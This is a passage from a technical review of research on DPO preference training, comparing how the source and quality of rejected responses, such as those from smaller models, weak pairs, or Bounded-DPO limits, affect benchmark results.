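| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |

The gains are 1.4 and 0.8 points, even though the gap nearly doubled in one case and more than tripled in the other.

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT on the best responses scored about the same as DPO with the worst responses as rejected ones (35.8 and 36.5). But the DPO model scored higher on MMLU (by 3.2 points), IFEval (3.3) and TruthfulQA (5.1). The two runs used different learning rates, so the rejected responses may not account for the whole difference.

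In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the pairs with ones that included a response from the model itself, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. This is more than any change of rejected response achieved in the main experiments. But their published procedure makes the model's response the chosen one whenever the reward model scores it higher, so the gain may come from improvements in the chosen responses.

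### Rejected responses from smaller models

The programming experiments of Cai and colleagues covered four Qwen2.5 models, which they call students. As in their test of reward calibration, DPO followed SFT on GPT-4o's solutions and paired correct GPT-4o programs with incorrect ones from other sources. For each student, only the source of the incorrect programs varied. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 held-out problems solved, averaged over four attempts:

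| Student | More SFT on chosen responses | DPO, rejected from smaller models | DPO, rejected from original student | DPO, rejected from student after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

For all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen model, using the smaller model's responses as the rejected ones worked better than using either version of the student's own responses. For the three smaller students, DPO with the student's own responses was worse than more SFT. Sampling from the smaller models took 1% to 50% of the computation needed to sample from the original student.

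Comparing whole datasets leaves open whether one of them was unusually good or bad, so Cai and colleagues also mixed sources. For the 14-billion-parameter student, they assigned each prompt at random either a rejected response from the original student or one from Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose steadily with the smaller model's share:

| Share from Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
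| Problems solved (%) | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

The first quarter accounted for about half of the total gain. A mixture with Qwen 3B responses showed the same trend, from 59.58% to 62.63%. The benefit does not depend on the smaller model belonging to the student's family.

The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 81.3% with responses from its original version and 82.0% to 83.2% with those from smaller Qwen models. The largest student scored 91.8% with responses from its original version and 91.5% to 92.7% with those from smaller models, so some smaller models' responses led to slightly lower scores.

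On programming, much of the difference also disappears when the model always picks its most likely next token instead of sampling. For the 14-billion-parameter student:

| Source of rejected responses | Most likely tokens | Average of four samples | At least one of four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Student after SFT | 63.3 | 58.2 | 73.7 |

The two models could solve nearly the same number of problems, but the one trained against its own responses did so less reliably. This may be because the squeezing effect reverses when training pushes down a likely output, and probability spreads over the alternatives. A student's own responses are likely under its policy, so training against them may make its samples more erratic. With a smaller model's responses, the squeezing effect could even help if the student's top choices are usually right.

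### Which parts of a rejected response help

A rejected response can help because it contains a specific mistake, because it is typical of weak programs, or simply because the model has something to push against. Cai and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by damaging the rejected responses in stages:

- In the matching condition, each prompt had a smaller model's incorrect answer to the same problem.
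- In the reassigned condition, it had an incorrect program written for another problem. The function name matched the new prompt, and the program failed at least one of the new tests.
- In the shuffled condition, the tokens of each reassigned program were in random order.
- In the gibberish condition, the rejected response was artificial text of the same length.

| Student | More SFT | Gibberish | Shuffled | Reassigned | Matching |
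|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response hardly improved on SFT, except for the smallest student, even though training lowered the likelihood of gibberish more than that of the real programs. A large fall in the rejected response's likelihood is therefore not useful in itself. Shuffled code helped a little more at every size, although it contained neither a working program nor a recognisable mistake. Reassigned programs did better still, and restoring their original pairing added 0.3 to 1.2 points for the three larger students and nothing for the smallest.

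Many of these steps are smaller than a point, which is about the sampling error in a single score. The order is more convincing than the individual differences because it is nearly the same for all four students. This consistency suggests that the model learns, in part, to avoid general features of a weak model's code.

Cai and colleagues use an example to explain why a student's own responses can be weak rejected responses. The correct program for returning the largest number in a list is `max(xs)`. If the rejected program is `min(xs)`, the two differ in the operation that matters, so DPO reinforces choosing the maximum. A near miss such as `max(0, max(xs))` fails only when every number is negative. It also chooses the maximum, so the upward and downward pushes on that step cancel, and the student learns only to avoid the unnecessary zero. After SFT on correct solutions, many of the student's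 failures may be near misses. This near miss would still be more useful than `min(xs)` for a student whose only remaining mistake is the unnecessary zero.

Near misses should also be relatively likely under the reference policy. Across sources, rejected responses that were less likely under it did produce better students, with correlations from −0.75 to −0.97. Each correlation covers only five to eight sources, so Cai and colleagues tested likelihood directly. They sampled eight responses per prompt from each source and chose either a less likely or a more likely one, matching length and the share of tests passed. The less likely responses gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

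But likelihood accounts for only part of the difference between sources. The less likely responses from the original 14-billion-parameter model had an average log-probability of −0.363 nats per token, the same as randomly picked responses from the 3-billion-parameter model. Yet the student solved 59.9% of the problems after training on the larger model's responses and 62.9% after training on the smaller model's.

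These results may be compatible with Ren and Sutherland's account, which implies that pushing down very unlikely responses does the most harm. Even the least likely responses selected here had a geometric mean token probability of about 0.5, far above the 0.10 at which Gate-DPO's sequence-level gate is half closed. Using less likely rejected responses may help at the probabilities tested here and still do harm at much lower ones.

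### Learning from two weak responses

In the work on smaller models, the chosen responses came from a model stronger than the student. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ask whether a pair can help when both responses are weak. They hypothesize that the difference in quality, or delta, can be enough, so a model may improve by learning to prefer one response to the other even if SFT on the better one would make the model worse.

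They first tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer, and SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised the average to 81.1, so that nearly every word was a heading. The model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more than any response in the training data. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed.

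The same happened with answer quality, though the effects were smaller. Geng and colleagues removed all responses from UltraFeedback that came from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. The larger Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training on the remaining data. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

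DPO's optimum shows how this can happen. In an invented example, the chosen responses are worse on average than those of the reference policy, but better than the rejected ones:

| Response | Reference | Chosen | Rejected | DPO optimum, β = 1 | DPO optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 30% | 20% | 52% | 98% |
| Fair | 40% | 40% | 40% | 35% | 2% |
| Bad | 20% | 30% | 40% | 13% | 0.05% |

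SFT would move the policy towards the chosen column and lower the share of good responses to 30%. DPO raises the share because good responses are 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues take their formula to mean that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO. They point out that the optimum equals π_w when β = 1 and the reference policy generates the rejected responses. But at the usual β of 0.1, the optimum can be much better than the chosen data.

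Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression. Each model in their setting is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between this direction and the true one. If one teacher has a cosine of 0.5 and another has 0.3, the difference between them points towards the truth by 0.2, even if the student already has a cosine of 0.8. Training on this difference helps the student when

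(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × (overlap of errors)

where α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the direction of the student's own error. In this example it has to be below 0.09, which is usually true in many dimensions, where unrelated errors are almost perpendicular. Training also has to stop in time, before the student picks up the teachers' errors.

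In a larger test, Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 8B model as Pan and colleagues. They used responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without a judge. The 8B model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, gave 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B already scored higher than the 8B model on AlpacaEval 2, so the pairing of the 1.5B and 0.5B models is a clearer case of improvement from weaker models' responses. The 1.5B model scored 66.2 on GSM8K, well below the 8B model's 76.0, but training on this pairing still raised the 8B model's score to 79.8.

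Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger quality differences between the chosen and rejected responses gave better results up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they matched the student's own level, and added little beyond it. Two pairings made the student worse than before training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32-billion-parameter model in one and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. The same chosen responses helped when paired with responses from smaller models, so here the rejected response determined whether DPO helped or harmed. In the two harmful runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning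 to avoid answers better than its own.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to reasoning by training Nemotron-8B on two kinds of preference pairs for mathematics problems. In the first kind, both solutions came from weak models, and a 7-billion-parameter model's solution was preferred to a 3-billion-parameter model's. The second kind paired correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. DPO gave similar gains on both, although SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

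Lee and colleagues also tried every combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses, all written by one model. Mathematics scores rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, and even training the model to prefer an incorrect solution to a correct one helped. Preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one worked best, but it scored only 1.1 points higher than the worst combination. On science and engineering questions, the two combinations with an incorrect rejected solution scored about 57.2 and the two with a correct one about 56.7. The researchers conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters in addition to the answer. But the gain from preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones could also be a general effect of the training, unrelated to any difference in quality.

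### How far the findings agree

The studies varied different properties of the rejected responses. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by whether the two responses come from the same source, and by whether a reward model or a fixed ranking of the sources determines which one is preferred. Pan and colleagues ranked responses from several sources with a reward model, so they varied the score, and the source depended on which response had that score. Cai and colleagues used only incorrect programs as rejected responses and varied their source. A reward model might have given similar scores to programs from two of these sources, in which case Pan and colleagues' experiments could have missed the difference between the sources.

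The effects of changing the rejected response are also similar in size. The largest were 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.8 on GSM8K in Pan and colleagues' experiments, and between 2.4 and 5.8 points, depending on the student, in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Pan and colleagues call the effect limited because changing the chosen response moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points. Cai and colleagues never changed the chosen response, so their results cannot show which matters more.

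The kind of task probably explains some of the rest. In open-ended chat, a judge rewards style and detail, which a model can copy from a good chosen response. A correct program or proof is harder to copy, because a new problem needs a new solution. The GSM8K scores of Pan and colleagues support this, since the chosen and rejected responses mattered equally on that benchmark. So does another result from Lee and colleagues. When they kept the rejected solutions fixed and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, mathematics scores hardly changed, although science and programming scores improved.

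The two studies that appear to conflict both found that rejected responses from the student's current policy, or a recent version of it, added little or nothing to SFT. Pan and colleagues predict this for unfiltered samples. Cai and colleagues used incorrect samples, for which the same calculation predicts a benefit in the first step. But their three smaller students did worse than with more SFT, and the largest did about equally well. Their rejected responses stayed fixed while the policy changed, so later steps may have trained the student against mistakes it no longer made.

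### What a limit on the rejected response gives up

When the rejected weight is smaller than the chosen weight, we can split the update into two parts. With k = d_l/d_w as before,

d_w s_w − d_l s_l = d_w[k(s_w − s_l) + (1 − k)s_w]

The part with s_w − s_l is the update that DPO would make, and the part with s_w alone is SFT on the chosen response. Bounded-DPO at λ = 0.5 starts with equal amounts of each and becomes almost pure SFT once the rejected response has lost a few nats. What the limit costs should therefore depend on how SFT on the chosen responses compares with DPO:

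| Data | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, best over worst (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o's code over a 3B model's | 60.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o's code over the 14B student's own | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| Weak UltraFeedback responses, Llama 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

In the first row, the limit should make little difference to the AlpacaEval 2 score. In the second, it could lower the score by up to 1.7 points, and in the third it could prevent most of the damage. A limit looks riskiest in the last row, where SFT on the chosen responses lowers the score by almost eight points. These estimates are rough because the SFT part of a limited loss is weaker than ordinary SFT, and the two parts of the loss interact during training.

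The loss of signal may also be smaller than the ceiling suggests. When the rejected responses came from the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered their log-likelihood by 63.5 nats on average, and nearly all of that drop lies beyond the point where Bounded-DPO stops lowering it. But the log-likelihood of gibberish responses fell even further without much benefit, so the useful learning may happen within the first few nats.

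In the experiment with bold headings, the chosen answers had three headings and the rejected answers had two. DPO kept pushing the model towards more headings until its answers were useless. Under Bounded-DPO, that push would fade and the model would mainly imitate the chosen answers. This would keep the headings from multiplying, but it would also hinder the extrapolation that lets a model improve on weak data.

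Cho and colleagues conclude that Bounded-DPO reduces sensitivity to the rejected response. The formula for k supports this, but their two training datasets differ in their prompts and chosen responses as well as their rejected responses, so the experiments do not test it directly. They leave online and iterative training, where the rejected responses keep changing, to future work. None of the studies cited here trained models with a bounded loss on several sets of rejected responses while keeping the prompts and chosen responses fixed.

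Cai and colleagues came closest to testing whether bounding the loss makes the source of rejected responses matter less. They compared three sources, but their method, reward calibration, rebalances the gradients instead of bounding the loss. Calibration did not reduce the effect of the source. The gap in accuracy between using the 3-billion-parameter model's responses and using those of the student after SFT grew from 1.0 to 2.2 points.

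Repeating that comparison with Bounded-DPO would help test the split above. If the split holds, students trained against their own responses should improve to roughly the level of further SFT, and the advantage of using the smaller models' responses should shrink. If that advantage persisted, most of the useful signal would have to come from the first few nats of suppression, and the limit would do little harm even where the rejected responses matter.
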